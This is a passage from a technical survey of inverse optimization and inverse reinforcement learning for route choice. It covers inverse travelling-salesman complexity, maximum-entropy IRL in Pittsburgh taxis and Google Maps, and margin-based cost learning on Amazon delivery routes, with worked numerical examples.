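| Is it at most a given number? | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is it at least a given number? | coNP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is it exactly a given number? | Dᴾ-complete | Dᴾ-complete |

It is easier to prove that no small enough change exists than to prove that one does. Even when someone supplies new costs within the limit, a checker still has to confirm that the observed tour is optimal at those costs. A few rival tours are enough to prove that no such change exists if no permitted change can satisfy all their constraints at once, just as three rivals ruled out every total below 5.5 in the six-city example. Such a proof needs at most one more rival than there are unknown costs.

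Their hardness proof allows targets that aren't valid solutions, so it doesn't directly cover observed tours. A simpler argument shows that the problem is hard for tours too. A change of zero is enough exactly when the tour is already optimal, and deciding whether a tour is optimal is coNP-complete.

But the inverse problem isn't much harder than the forward one. With a perfect forward solver, an analyst could solve it in a polynomial number of calls if the measure is the total absolute change or the largest change. This places it in the class Δ₂ᴾ, the set of problems a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to NP questions. The bound relies on the ellipsoid method, a theoretical algorithm for linear programs. With the simple loop, the number of rounds can grow exponentially.

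### When the driver uses a heuristic

All these methods assume that the driver found the cheapest tour, but drivers and commercial routing programs often follow a simpler rule. In *Some Inverse Traveling Salesman Problems*, Chung and Demange (2008) therefore look for the smallest change in costs at which a given algorithm can return the observed tour, whether or not that tour is optimal.

The closest-neighbour rule, for example, always goes to the nearest city not yet visited and returns to the start at the end. For a driver who starts at A and takes ABCD, this requires AB to be at most AC and at most DA, and BC to be at most BD. All three conditions hold at the prior costs of the four-city example, so those costs need no correction to explain this driver's tour. An analyst who assumed the tour was optimal would change the costs by 2, even though they may have been right. The analyst can't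 tell from a single tour which account is correct, and needs to know how the driver plans or to see more tours, such as the thousands from Amazon drivers in a later section.

Another common rule, 2-opt, starts from any tour and exchanges two roads for two others whenever this lowers the cost, stopping when no such exchange does. A tour is therefore a possible result of 2-opt if none of its n(n − 3)/2 exchanges lowers its cost. For 20 cities this means 170 linear conditions, compared with about 6 × 10¹⁶ rival tours. If the costs can take any non-negative value, finding the smallest total absolute change in them is a small linear program.

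Restricting the costs can make the problem hard again. Chung and Demange consider networks where every road must cost either 1 or 2. Chung and Park (2019) summarise this line of work in *Partial Inverse Traveling Salesman Problems on the Line*. The inverse problem can be solved in polynomial time for the closest-neighbour rule, but for 2-opt it is NP-hard when the costs are limited to 1 and 2. If the analyst has observed only part of the tour, it is NP-hard for both rules.

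Chung and Park study stops along a straight line, such as shelves in a warehouse aisle, where the analyst adjusts the positions of the stops instead of the road costs. Suppose a worker serves every stop on the way out and visits stops recorded at 2, 5 and 4 metres in that order. The last two positions cannot both be right. The analyst can correct the order with a total shift of 1 metre by moving either stop to the other's position or moving both to a point in between. Even when the analyst knows only a sequence of consecutive stops, Chung and Park's algorithm finds the smallest total shift in polynomial time, whether the worker follows this rule or takes any optimal tour.

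## Taxi drivers and Google Maps: inverse reinforcement learning on roads

Drivers making the same trip often take different roads, so usually no set of costs fits a large collection of routes exactly, apart from useless ones such as all zeros. In the 2000s, researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) addressed this by giving every route a probability that falls as its cost rises, then looking for the costs that make the observed routes most probable. A team at Carnegie Mellon University tried this on taxi trips in Pittsburgh in 2008, and a team at Google later extended it to the world's road network.

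### A trip as a series of choices

To treat a trip as a Markov decision process, let V(i) be the lowest cost of getting from node i to the destination t. Then V(t) = 0, and for every other node

V(i) = the minimum, over all edges i→j, of c(i→j) + V(j).

This is the Bellman equation for a deterministic process, in which each action has only one possible result. The general version also averages over the states an action might lead to.

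At the prior costs of the five-edge example, V(b) = 3, V(a) = min(4, 2 + 3) = 4 and V(s) = min(3 + 4, 2 + 3) = 5. The edges that attain these minimums form a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. Here the policy is to go from s to b, and from either a or b straight to t. Unlike the route s-b-t, the policy also covers a, which the traveller never reaches.

| Route problem | Inverse reinforcement learning |
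|---|---|
| Node | State |
| Edge | Action |
| Edge cost | Minus the reward |
| Observed route | Demonstration |
| Solver | Planner, which computes an optimal policy |
| Explaining set | All rewards under which the observed policy is optimal |
| Potential shift | Potential-based reward shaping |

The road studies below treat road segments as states and turns as actions, so a left turn can have its own cost. Each destination defines a separate decision process, but a road's cost is the same for every destination, so the analyst can learn one set of costs from trips to many places.

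### Early methods: choosing a reward or matching behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began by describing the explaining set, which contains all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. To choose among them, they used a linear program that favors small rewards and a large total margin, summed over all states, between the observed action and the second-best action. A limit on the size of each reward keeps the program's objective from growing without bound.

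We can adapt the program to the five-edge graph by requiring costs between 0 and 10. Suppose the traveller takes s-a-t, and would go from b to t. At s, the margin of the observed choice is the cost of s-b-t minus the cost of s-a-t. At a, it is the cost of a-b-t minus the cost of a→t. The cost of b→t adds to both margins. If the penalty is less than 1 per unit of cost, the program sets s→b, a→b and b→t to 10 and the other two edges to 0. If the penalty is between 1 and 2, only b→t stays at 10. If it is above 2, all the costs are 0. The first two answers describe travellers with different costs, and the observed choices don't help us set the penalty.

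The program also requires the expert's whole policy, but an observer usually has only some of the expert's trajectories, as Mario Martin points out in his lecture notes on the method. Ng and Russell proposed another algorithm for that case.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that reproducing good behaviour may not require knowing the true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which for a driver might be kilometres of motorway and the number of left turns. If a learner's trips contain on average as much of each feature as the expert's, both earn the same average reward whatever the weights are, so the learner can do as well as the expert without knowing them.

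Abbeel and Ng's algorithm resembles the cutting-plane loop for tours. It starts with a list containing one arbitrary policy. Each round, it finds weights at which the expert beats every listed policy by the widest margin, then uses a planner to compute the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. The loop stops when the margin is small enough, and a random mixture of the listed policies then nearly matches the expert's feature totals. They proved that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

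Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a highway simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" style avoided collisions, and the "nasty" one hit as many cars as possible. The learned policies resembled the demonstrations in all five cases. As expected, the weight on collisions was negative for the nice driver (−0.077) and positive for the nasty one (0.234). But it was also slightly positive, at 0.009, for a driver who was supposed to stay in the middle lane and ignore other cars. Their guarantee covers only the behaviour, not the weights.

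### From matching to probabilities

Many mixtures of routes can have the same average feature totals. If three routes take 10, 20 and 30 minutes, a driver who averages 20 minutes might always take the middle one, or alternate between the other two. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed choosing the highest-entropy distribution that matches the observed averages. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so this choice adds no preference between routes beyond what the averages require. For an average of 20 minutes, it gives each route a probability of one third.

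To find the distribution in general, write p(x) for the probability of route x. The task is to maximise the entropy, −Σ p(x) log p(x), while keeping the expected use of each edge equal to its observed average. Lagrange's method attaches a multiplier to each of these requirements. If c is the list of multipliers, setting the derivative to zero makes log p(x) equal to −⟨c, x⟩ plus a constant, and therefore

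p(x) = exp(−⟨c, x⟩) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(−⟨c, x⟩) over all routes. The multipliers act as edge costs. Routes with equal costs are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost divides a route's probability by e, or about 2.7. If the driver in the example averages 15 minutes instead of 20, the three probabilities become 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%, and every extra ten minutes multiplies the probability by 0.43.

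Under the prior costs of the five-edge graph, the routes s-a-t, s-b-t and s-a-b-t have costs of 7, 5 and 8 and probabilities of 0.114, 0.844 and 0.042, respectively.

A city has far too many routes to list, but a calculation that Ziebart and colleagues call the backward pass can add them up one node at a time. It starts with Z(t) = 1 and works back from the destination. For every other node, Z(i) is the sum of exp(−c(i→j)) × Z(j) over the edges leaving i:

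- Z(b) = e⁻³ = 0.0498
- Z(a) = e⁻⁴ + e⁻² × 0.0498 = 0.0251
- Z(s) = e⁻³ × 0.0251 + e⁻² × 0.0498 = 0.00799

This has the same structure as the Bellman equation, with a sum over edges in place of the minimum. Dividing each term by the total for its node gives the probability of each turn. The traveller goes from s to a with probability 0.156 and from a to t with probability 0.731, whose product is the 0.114 found above. A forward pass then starts with probability 1 at s and divides it among the edges using these turn probabilities, which gives the expected use of each edge.

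### One gradient step

The best costs make the observed routes most probable. For a single route x̂, the log-probability is −⟨c, x̂⟩ − log Z. The derivative of this log-probability with respect to the reward on an edge is the observed use of that edge minus its expected use. To improve the fit, we lower the cost of each edge that the traveller used more than the model predicts, and raise the cost of each edge used less. The table shows one step of size 1 after observing s-a-t.

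| Edge | Observed use | Expected use | Difference | Old cost | New cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s→a | 1 | 0.156 | 0.844 | 3 | 2.156 |
| a→t | 1 | 0.114 | 0.886 | 4 | 3.114 |
| s→b | 0 | 0.844 | −0.844 | 2 | 2.844 |
| b→t | 0 | 0.886 | −0.886 | 3 | 3.886 |
| a→b | 0 | 0.042 | −0.042 | 2 | 2.042 |

The probability of s-a-t rises from 0.114 to 0.774. If the traveller never takes another route, further steps keep pushing the costs apart, and the probability approaches 1 without reaching it. If the traveller's routes vary more, the costs converge. For example, if the traveller takes s-a-t on six days out of ten, s-b-t on three and s-a-b-t on one, the best fit makes s-b-t cost log 2 = 0.69 more than s-a-t, and s-a-b-t cost log 6 = 1.79 more than s-a-t. The problem is convex on a road network, so gradient steps can't get stuck at a second-best solution.

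The explaining set gave only inequalities between route totals, whereas the frequencies of the routes now determine the differences exactly. Zero costs no longer fit any data, since they imply that the three routes are equally likely, which data can contradict. Multiplying all costs by ten now changes the predictions too, but only because the model assumes how random the traveller is. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) explain in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that larger costs combined with proportionally more noise would produce the same choices. The frequencies also don't determine how a route's total divides among its edges, since a potential shift changes none of the probabilities.

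### The economists' version

Transport economists independently arrived at nearly the same model, which Fosgerau and colleagues published in 2013 as the recursive logit. In this model, a traveller who reaches a junction discovers an extra random cost on each road ahead, such as a queue that the analyst can't see. The traveller then picks the road with the lowest total of known cost, random cost and expected cost for the rest of the trip. If the random costs are independent and follow the extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve, the model gives the same route probabilities as Ziebart and colleagues' model. Zimmermann and Frejinger call the two models equivalent.

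The two methods compute Z differently. Ziebart and colleagues repeat the backward pass for a large fixed number of rounds, which approximates Z on a network with loops. The equations for Z are linear, so users of the recursive logit solve them directly. According to *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022), the repeated pass is less efficient on large networks, but the direct solution generally doesn't work with nonlinear cost models such as neural networks.

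The economists also want to interpret the costs. If the model assigns a cost of 0.2 to a minute of travel and 0.6 to a euro of toll, the traveller would pay €1 to save three minutes, or €20 to save an hour. The unknown amount of noise cancels out of the ratio between the two costs. Tran and colleagues caution that such a figure is still valid only if nothing left out of the model is correlated with time or tolls.

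The maximum-entropy model and a competing model assign different probabilities to routes that overlap. If three equally good routes lead from A to B and two of them begin on the same road, the maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The competing model sets the probabilities at each junction by comparing the best route after each turn. It gives one half to the route with its own first road and one quarter to each of the others. Ziebart and colleagues consider this a defect, because routes of equal cost should be equally likely.

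But if the two overlapping routes differ only in their last block, many drivers would regard them as a single option, so probabilities of a half for the separate route and a quarter for each overlapping one may be closer to the truth. Researchers have therefore developed versions of the recursive logit in which similar routes share some of their random cost. These versions are much slower to fit. In a study of cyclists on a network of 42,384 links, which Zimmermann and Frejinger cite, the basic model took one hour to estimate, and one that allowed random costs to be correlated took 336 hours.

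### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They matched the records to a network of over 300,000 road segments with 900,000 possible transitions between them. They then split the records into about 13,000 trips. After discarding roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, they used a fifth of the remaining trips for training and kept 7,403 for testing.

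The team described each route by 22 numbers, which record the miles driven on each category of road type, speed and lane count, and how many times the driver went straight or turned left, right, hard left or hard right. The model learns one weight for each number rather than a separate cost for each road segment. To save time, the team compared each trip with a fixed class of reasonably good routes rather than with every possible route.

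The comparison included a model that always predicts the fastest route, assuming a fixed speed for each road. It also included maximum margin planning, the method behind the Amazon study in the next section, and the junction-by-junction model. The team tested the junction-by-junction model in two ways, using its most probable route and the lowest-cost route under its learned costs.

| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
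|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Junction by junction, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Junction by junction, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-entropy model does best on every measure. It matched at least 90% of the driver's route on about ten percentage points more trips than the fastest route did. That lead comes more from learning the weights at all than from entropy, since the junction-by-junction costs already account for more than seven of those points. The model's clearest advantage is in average log probability, where it scored 1.06 higher than its competitor, which means it typically gave the driver's actual route almost three times the probability. Nearly half of its predicted routes still differed from the real ones over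 more than a tenth of the distance. The features did not include time of day or weather, which the team planned to add.

Probabilities also let us guess where a driver is going. Suppose a traveller in the five-edge graph is equally likely to be going from s to b or to t, and we see the traveller take s→a. At the prior costs, someone going to t does this with probability 0.156. Someone going to b does it with probability 0.047, because the detour costs 5 instead of 2. By Bayes' theorem, the destination is t with probability 77%. Ziebart and colleagues used the same calculation to choose between five destinations in Pittsburgh from the first part of a trip.

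### A road network with 200 million states

The graph behind Google Maps has about 200 million road segments. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) explain why the unmodified 2008 method can't handle it. Every gradient step needs a backward and a forward pass for each destination in the batch. The backward pass starts at the destination and needs at least as many rounds as there are segments between the two most distant points in the graph. The features of all the roads also don't fit in the processors' fast memory.

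Barnes and colleagues learn a cost for each road segment. This cost is the same for every destination, so Google can compute it once, store it, and use an ordinary shortest-path program to answer each request. Many newer methods learn a policy directly, but a policy depends on the destination, and 200 million destinations times 200 million segments makes 4 × 10¹⁶ combinations. Barnes and colleagues also rejected the simpler option of learning to rank the five or so routes that Google Maps already proposes, because the route that the driver took is often not among them.

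They first divided the world into regions and trained a separate cost model for each, using only the trips in that region. Within each region, they compressed the graph. Processors store it as a table with one row per node and enough columns for the node with the most exits, so most rows contain padding. Splitting a node with many exits into several nodes with fewer exits reduces the number of columns. Merging a node that has only one exit into the next node reduces the number of rows without removing any choice of route. In tests, the two steps cut the average number of nodes from 124,402 to 84,944 and the number of columns from 4.9 to 3. Training ran 2.7 times as fast, with almost no change in the quality of the routes.

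Barnes and colleagues shortened the backward pass by choosing better starting values, which made training 16% faster. The 2008 method starts with zero at every node except the destination, and the values spread outwards from there. Barnes and colleagues instead start each node with the value given by its lowest-cost route to the destination, which Dijkstra's algorithm finds quickly. In the five-edge example, this starts Z(s) at e⁻⁵ = 0.0067, already 84% of its final value.

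Their main algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning, limits random choices to the next H steps from each point on the observed route. After those steps, the driver is assumed to follow the lowest-cost route to the destination. With H = 1 in the five-edge graph, a traveller at s compares the best route through a, which costs 7, with the best through b, which costs 5. The probability of going to a is 0.119, and everyone who does so continues straight to t. With H = 2 the model also includes the detour from a to b, and the probability rises to the full 0.156.

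Setting H to infinity gives the maximum-entropy model, H = 1 gives the junction-by-junction model, and H = 0 gives maximum margin planning without its margin term. Of the values tried, H = 10 gave the best routes, and training was 70% faster than with the 2008 method. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan in a similar way, weighing nearby alternatives and approximating the rest. Their experiment compares the accuracy of algorithms, though, so it is weak evidence about how drivers think.

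A finite horizon also avoids a numerical problem, which is that the full sum over routes can be infinite. The sum includes routes with loops, and there are more long routes than short ones. Suppose every junction has three onward edges, each with cost c. Adding one more edge triples the number of routes and divides the weight of each by eᶜ, so the sum is finite only if c is greater than log 3, or about 1.1. Barnes and colleagues prove the general condition, which involves the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the edge costs. In practice, they saw training become unstable when costs came close to zero.

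### What the Google model learned

The data came from people using the app's navigation mode over two weeks. Training used 110 million trips and testing used 10 million. The average car trip was 9.7 kilometres long and covered about 100 road segments.

The starting costs were predicted travel times plus penalties that engineers had set by hand, for example for U-turns and unpaved roads. Barnes and colleagues compared three ways to adjust them. The first was a linear function of road features with 3,900 parameters, and the second was a neural network with 144,000. The third gave every edge in the world its own correction, which took 360 million parameters, and penalized the sum of the corrections' absolute values. This penalty keeps the costs close to their starting values, much as Burton and Toint stayed close to the planners' figures. But where Burton and Toint used exact constraints to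 fit the observed routes, this method penalizes costs that make those routes improbable.

The team tested all the methods in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Nottingham, then trained the best one worldwide for cars. The table shows the share of trips in those areas for which the lowest-cost route matched the driver's exactly.

| Method | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted travel time | 40.3% | 45.1% |
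| Travel time plus manual penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Receding horizon, linear | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Receding horizon, neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Receding horizon, edge corrections | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Receding horizon, network and edge corrections | 50.3% | 55.6% |
| Maximum entropy, network and edge corrections | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| Junction by junction, network and edge corrections | 49.9% | 55.5% |

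For cars worldwide, the match rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. The relative gain for two-wheelers was about 24%, but only across the nine areas. The choice of learning algorithm made little difference to accuracy. With the same cost model, the receding-horizon method beat the next-best one by about 0.2 percentage points for either kind of vehicle, and neither difference was significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.051 and 0.122). The method's main benefit is speed, because most of the accuracy gain came from corrections to individual edges, which are practical only if training is fast enough. The worldwide model took 1.4 years of processor time to train.

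The largest corrections show that the learned costs reflect map errors as well as drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the original costs sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The model lowered the cost of the gated segment. In Spokane, the map wrongly showed a stretch blocked by flexible posts as open to cars, and the model learned a high cost for it. These corrections give better directions, but someone who read them as preferences would misunderstand why the costs changed.

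The edge corrections also show that a model can be good at finding the best route but poor at describing how drivers behave. Used alone, they matched more car trips exactly than the neural network did, but they gave the drivers' routes a much lower average log probability (−26.7, against −3.6 for the network). This doesn't matter for a navigation app, which needs only the best route, but it would matter for a planner who wants to know how traffic will divide between two roads.

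Barnes and colleagues think the main limit on their method is the quality of the recorded routes. Even after they filtered the data, some learned costs would not reflect what drivers want. They also used fixed predictions of travel time, so a driver's detour around a traffic jam could count as a mismatch. Models trained in one region did worse in others. Local preferences may be the reason, as the researchers suggest, but the edge corrections could not transfer anyway, because each applies to a single road.

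### Drivers who follow the app

A more serious difficulty is that navigation users see a recommended route before they choose. In their work on Amap, a large Chinese navigation service, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026, *Customizable and Jointly Optimized Route Planning*) report that over 95% of users of online navigation follow the top recommendation. Suppose that travellers are indifferent between two routes, and 95% take the one an app recommends. Fitting the maximum-entropy model to their choices gives that route a lower cost, by log(95/5) = 2.9. If the app then adopts the new costs, it will favour the same route more strongly. The filters that Barnes and colleagues describe remove loops, poor GPS signals and unusually long trips, but they do not separate a driver's own choice from the app's.

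Tran and colleagues raise the same objection to the Google study and add others that apply to any model of this kind. A driver who avoids a toll road may dislike paying, but may also have a child to drop at school, lack a suitable vehicle, not know the road, or be escaping congestion caused by other drivers. A gap in the GPS record can also make it look as if the driver avoided the road. A flexible cost model can fit the data in all these cases and still predict well, until a change in the toll shows that its explanation was wrong.

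Their review covers work up to August 2026, and its representative studies include no later road model on the scale of Google's. Recent IRL studies of travel have moved towards modelling whole days, using surveys or phone records to learn how people combine activities and trips. In road routing, there is evidence that learned costs can predict trips to destinations absent from the training data. Tran and colleagues found much less evidence on how well such costs transfer to other cities or predict how drivers respond to a real toll or closure.

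Zhao and colleagues avoid the feedback problem by having the designer state the preference rather than inferring it from the chosen routes. For example, the designer might ask to minimise congestion as long as time and distance stay within 1.2 times their lowest possible values. The system uses recorded trips only to estimate properties of routes, such as travel time. It first finds all routes that no other route beats on distance, time, tolls, traffic lights and turns together. It then learns weights for these five quantities so that the routes with the lowest weighted sum satisfy the stated preference. Zhao and colleagues report better routes than those from earlier methods in city-wide tests.

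Travel time is sensible to estimate this way because a road takes about as long to drive whether or not an app suggested it. But the system also estimates how likely users are to leave a recommended route, and the app's earlier recommendations may have influenced that choice.

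## Amazon delivery drivers: learning costs from thousands of tours

Amazon's delivery drivers, like the users of a navigation app, receive a computed route before they set off, and they often deviate from it. According to Amazon Science's *Amazon, MIT team up to add driver know-how to delivery-routing models*, drivers have knowledge that the planning software lacks, such as which roads are hard to navigate, where they can park and which stops go well together. In 2021 Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held a competition to capture this knowledge. Entrants had to predict the order in which an experienced driver would visit a list of stops. A team at Delft University of Technology later applied inverse optimization to the competition's data, learning costs from thousands of tours instead of one.

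### The competition and its winner

*2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, which come from routes driven in five American metropolitan areas in 2018. Amazon released 6,112 routes for training and kept back 3,072 for the test. An average training route has 148 stops and takes about eight hours. The data include the travel time between every two stops and the order in which the driver visited them. Each stop also has a zone code, such as A-2.1D, which Amazon devised for its own planning. Amazon rated the training routes as high, medium or low quality based on driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity. The test contained only high-quality routes, so it rewarded imitating the drivers of those routes.

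The score multiplies two measures of the difference between the predicted and actual order of stops. The first depends only on the stops' positions in the two sequences. The second is the average penalty per edit when turning one sequence into the other, where the penalty is larger if the stops involved are far apart in travel time. A perfect prediction scores 0.

MIT News reported that more than 2,000 people took part, in 229 teams. *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (Cook, Held and Helsgaun, 2021) describes the winning method, which learns no costs. It keeps Amazon's travel times and looks for a fast tour that satisfies a list of rules. The program starts from some tour and exchanges three or four edges at a time. It accepts an exchange only if the tour becomes faster and the total penalty for broken rules does not rise.

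The rules come from patterns in the drivers' tours. Drivers usually finish one zone before starting another, and they tend to follow the zone codes up or down. One driver visited A-2.1D, A-2.2D and A-2.3D, then came back through A-2.3C, A-2.2C and A-2.1C. The program also finds the past route from the same depot that shares the most zones with the new one, giving extra weight to better-rated routes, and copies parts of its zone order. Cook and colleagues used 1,107 high-quality training routes with no failed deliveries to measure the effect of adding these rules.

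| Rules | Score |
|---|---|
| None (random order) | 0.9155 |
| None (fastest tour) | 0.0703 |
| Finish each zone before the next | 0.0487 |
| Also group zones by parts of their codes | 0.0382 |
| Also follow the codes in order | 0.0278 |
| Also copy zone order from a similar past route | 0.0205 |
| Finish each zone, in the driver's actual zone order | 0.0051 |

The last row shows that the order of the zones accounts for most of the score and the order of stops within a zone matters little, though it could not have been a contest entry because it uses the answer. On the hidden test routes, the winning program scored 0.0248 and the runner-up 0.0353. Amazon allowed each entry twelve hours to train, and the winning program used 109 seconds.

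### From stops to zones

Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*, assumed that each driver takes the tour with the lowest total cost, and tried to learn those costs. They couldn't do this for individual addresses, because Amazon had altered the coordinates to protect customers' privacy. But the same zones appear in many routes, so they treated each zone as a node and learned a cost for each directed edge between two zones. Every zone belongs to one depot, so each depot has its own set of costs. The largest depot, in Los Angeles, has 1,133 training routes, averaging 23 zones each.

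A zone tour visits each zone once, but drivers sometimes leave a zone and come back. The team places such a zone in the tour at the visit with the most consecutive stops. If the stops of a route lie in zones A, B, B, A, A, C and C, the zone tour is B, A, C, because the second visit to A has more stops than the first.

To predict a new route, a solver first finds the tour of the required zones with the lowest total learned cost. A second solver then uses Amazon's travel times to find a fast order for the individual stops, with large penalties for any move that breaks the zone order.

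The model uses one set of costs for all the drivers at a depot, although two drivers with the same zones may visit them in different orders. As with the taxi trips, no useful set of costs is likely to fit every tour exactly, so the team minimises the average misfit over all tours.

### A loss with a margin

Their measure of misfit is the augmented suboptimality loss, which Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues had introduced in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*. For an observed route x̂ it is

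loss(c) = ⟨c, x̂⟩ − min over x in X of [⟨c, x⟩ − d(x̂, x)],

where d(x̂, x) is the number of edges that belong to only one of the two routes. Without d, the loss would be the extra cost of the observed route over the cheapest one, which is zero when all costs are zero. With d, the observed route has to beat every rival by at least the number of edges in which they differ, and the loss is the largest shortfall. A very different route must be much more expensive, while a similar one may cost almost the same. All-zero costs no longer fit, because they provide no margin at all.

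Computing the loss means finding the route with the lowest value of cost minus distance, which looks like a new and harder problem. But route vectors contain only zeros and ones. An edge that the driver used adds 1 to the distance if x leaves it out, and any other edge adds 1 if x uses it. Therefore

−d(x̂, x) = ⟨2x̂ − 1, x⟩ − (number of edges in x̂),

where the 1 in the inner product stands for a list of ones. The last term is the same for every x. The solver only has to add 1 to the cost of each edge that the driver used, subtract 1 from the cost of every other edge, and find the cheapest tour as usual. Some of the adjusted costs may be negative, but this is harmless for tours. All tours of the same zones have equally many edges, so adding a constant to every edge makes the costs positive again without changing the ranking.

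Let x* be the tour that the solver returns at the adjusted costs. The update with step size η is

c ← max(0, c − η(x̂ − x*)).

The algorithm subtracts η from the cost of each edge that only the driver used and adds η to the cost of each edge that only the solver used. Edges that both or neither used keep their cost, and no cost can fall below zero. The algorithm makes one update per route and goes through all the routes in random order, reshuffling them before each new pass. Another version multiplies the costs by e^(−η) or e^η instead of subtracting or adding η, so large costs change by more than small ones.

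The maximum-entropy step in the previous section has the same form, observed use minus expected use. Its expected use is an average over all possible routes, which is impractical to compute for tours of twenty zones. The method here replaces that average with a single tour, which can come from any tour solver, even an approximate one. With Google's OR-Tools, which does not guarantee the best tour, the final Amazon score was 0.0306, compared with 0.0302 for an exact solver.

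### Three steps on the five-edge graph

Suppose the traveller takes s-a-t, and learning starts at the prior costs with a step size of 0.5. The required margin for each other route is the number of edges in which it differs from s-a-t, which is four for s-b-t and three for s-a-b-t. In the first step, the adjusted costs are 4 for s→a, 5 for a→t, 1 for s→b, 2 for b→t and 1 for a→b. The routes then cost 9 (s-a-t), 3 (s-b-t) and 7 (s-a-b-t), so the solver returns s-b-t. The update lowers the costs of s→a and a→t by 0.5 each and raises the costs of s→b and b→t by 0.5 each. The solver returns s-b-t again in the next two steps.

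| Step | c, in the usual edge order | s-a-t | s-b-t | s-a-b-t | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 4, 2, 3, 2) | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 1 | (2.5, 3.5, 2.5, 3.5, 2) | 6 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | (2, 3, 3, 4, 2) | 5 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | (1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 2) | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The first step produces a tie, at the same costs that Burton and Toint's least-squares program finds. Without the margin, the loss would already be zero at this point. After the third step, s-a-t costs 4 and s-b-t costs 8, so they differ by exactly the required margin.

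Suppose the traveller takes s-a-t on 60% of days and s-b-t on the rest. If s-b-t costs δ more than s-a-t, with δ between −4 and 4, the average loss is 0.6(4 − δ) + 0.4(4 + δ) = 4 − 0.2δ. The loss is lowest at δ = 4 and rises beyond that. The minimum is also at δ = 4 for a traveller who takes s-a-t on 90% of days. The maximum-entropy model would assign these two travellers different costs, because its cost difference grows with how often the traveller takes the preferred route. The margin method finds costs that favour the more common route, which is enough to predict a single tour.

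### Robots, noisy data and online learning

The margin comes from robotics, where many robots use a planner to find the lowest-cost path across a map on which each type of terrain has a cost. Engineers used to set these costs by hand. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) learned them from paths that an expert had drawn. In each round, their planner finds the path with the lowest cost after subtracting a bonus for straying from the expert's path. The method then updates the terrain costs by comparing the terrain along the two paths.

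In one test, Ratliff and colleagues gave the method a single example path on a satellite image. The planner then followed roads in a different area if the example had followed a road, and stayed under trees if the example had done so. In another test, a trainer marked areas as low, medium or high cost by hand after seeing the costs the method had learned. The hand-marked costs still produced considerably worse paths than the learned costs did.

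*Learning in Inverse Optimization* shows that the augmented loss reproduces maximum margin planning when the analyst counts differing edges and penalises the length of the cost vector. By contrast, the Amazon study learns a separate cost for each edge instead of weights for shared features, and it has no penalty term. The starting costs, which are straight-line distances between zone centres, therefore act as the prior.

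Researchers in inverse optimization developed similar methods while working on noisy data. Zattoni Scroccaro (2024), in *Inverse Optimization Theory and Applications to Routing Problems*, lists four losses that researchers in the field proposed between 2011 and 2018. The most direct is the predictability loss, the distance between the observed decision and the one the model predicts. It is hard to minimise because it changes in jumps. In the five-edge example it stays at 4 differing edges until the routes tie, so making a small change in costs doesn't show which direction is better. The suboptimality loss, the version without d, falls smoothly from 2 to 0, but all-zero costs also bring it to 0. The augmented loss avoids both problems. It is convex in c, and it is never smaller than the number of edges where the predicted and observed routes differ, because the predicted route is one of the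 routes it compares with the observed one.

In online learning, the observations arrive one at a time and the analyst updates the costs after each. Chan and colleagues describe it as a way to handle data sets or forward problems that are too large for the standard methods. Ratliff and colleagues proved that in this setting, if some weights satisfy every margin, the total error over n examples grows only slightly faster than the square root of n, so the average error tends to zero. This guarantee covers errors in the paths, and the learned weights may still differ from the expert's. The Amazon algorithm already uses one route per update, so a company could adapt it to learn from delivery routes as they come in.

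### Measuring errors in costs and in routes

Ratliff and colleagues use the costs only to reproduce behaviour, without assuming that a true reward exists, whereas Zattoni Scroccaro's aim in the thesis is to learn why people act as they do. The difference matters even in the five-edge example. If the traveller's true costs were those after step 2 in the table, the costs after step 3 would predict the same route, but four of the five would be wrong by 0.5.

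Nobody knows the true costs of Amazon's drivers, so the Delft team also tested the method on a simulated problem in which the true costs were the actual driving times. They took a real delivery problem from a 2022 competition, with up to 15 vehicles and 200 customers, each with a delivery time window. The team created 50 problems for training and testing by shuffling the time windows among the customers, and had a solver plan the routes for each. The learning algorithm received the time windows and the routes, but not the driving times, and started from straight-line distances.

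The team then measured three things: the difference between the learned and true costs, the difference between the routes they produce, and the extra driving time of the routes planned with the learned costs. Two very different routes may take almost the same time, so a large error in the route may add little driving time. The comparison included the cutting-plane method and an earlier version of the algorithm that draws its training examples at random instead of going through a shuffled list. Over five random data sets, the new algorithm did much better than both.

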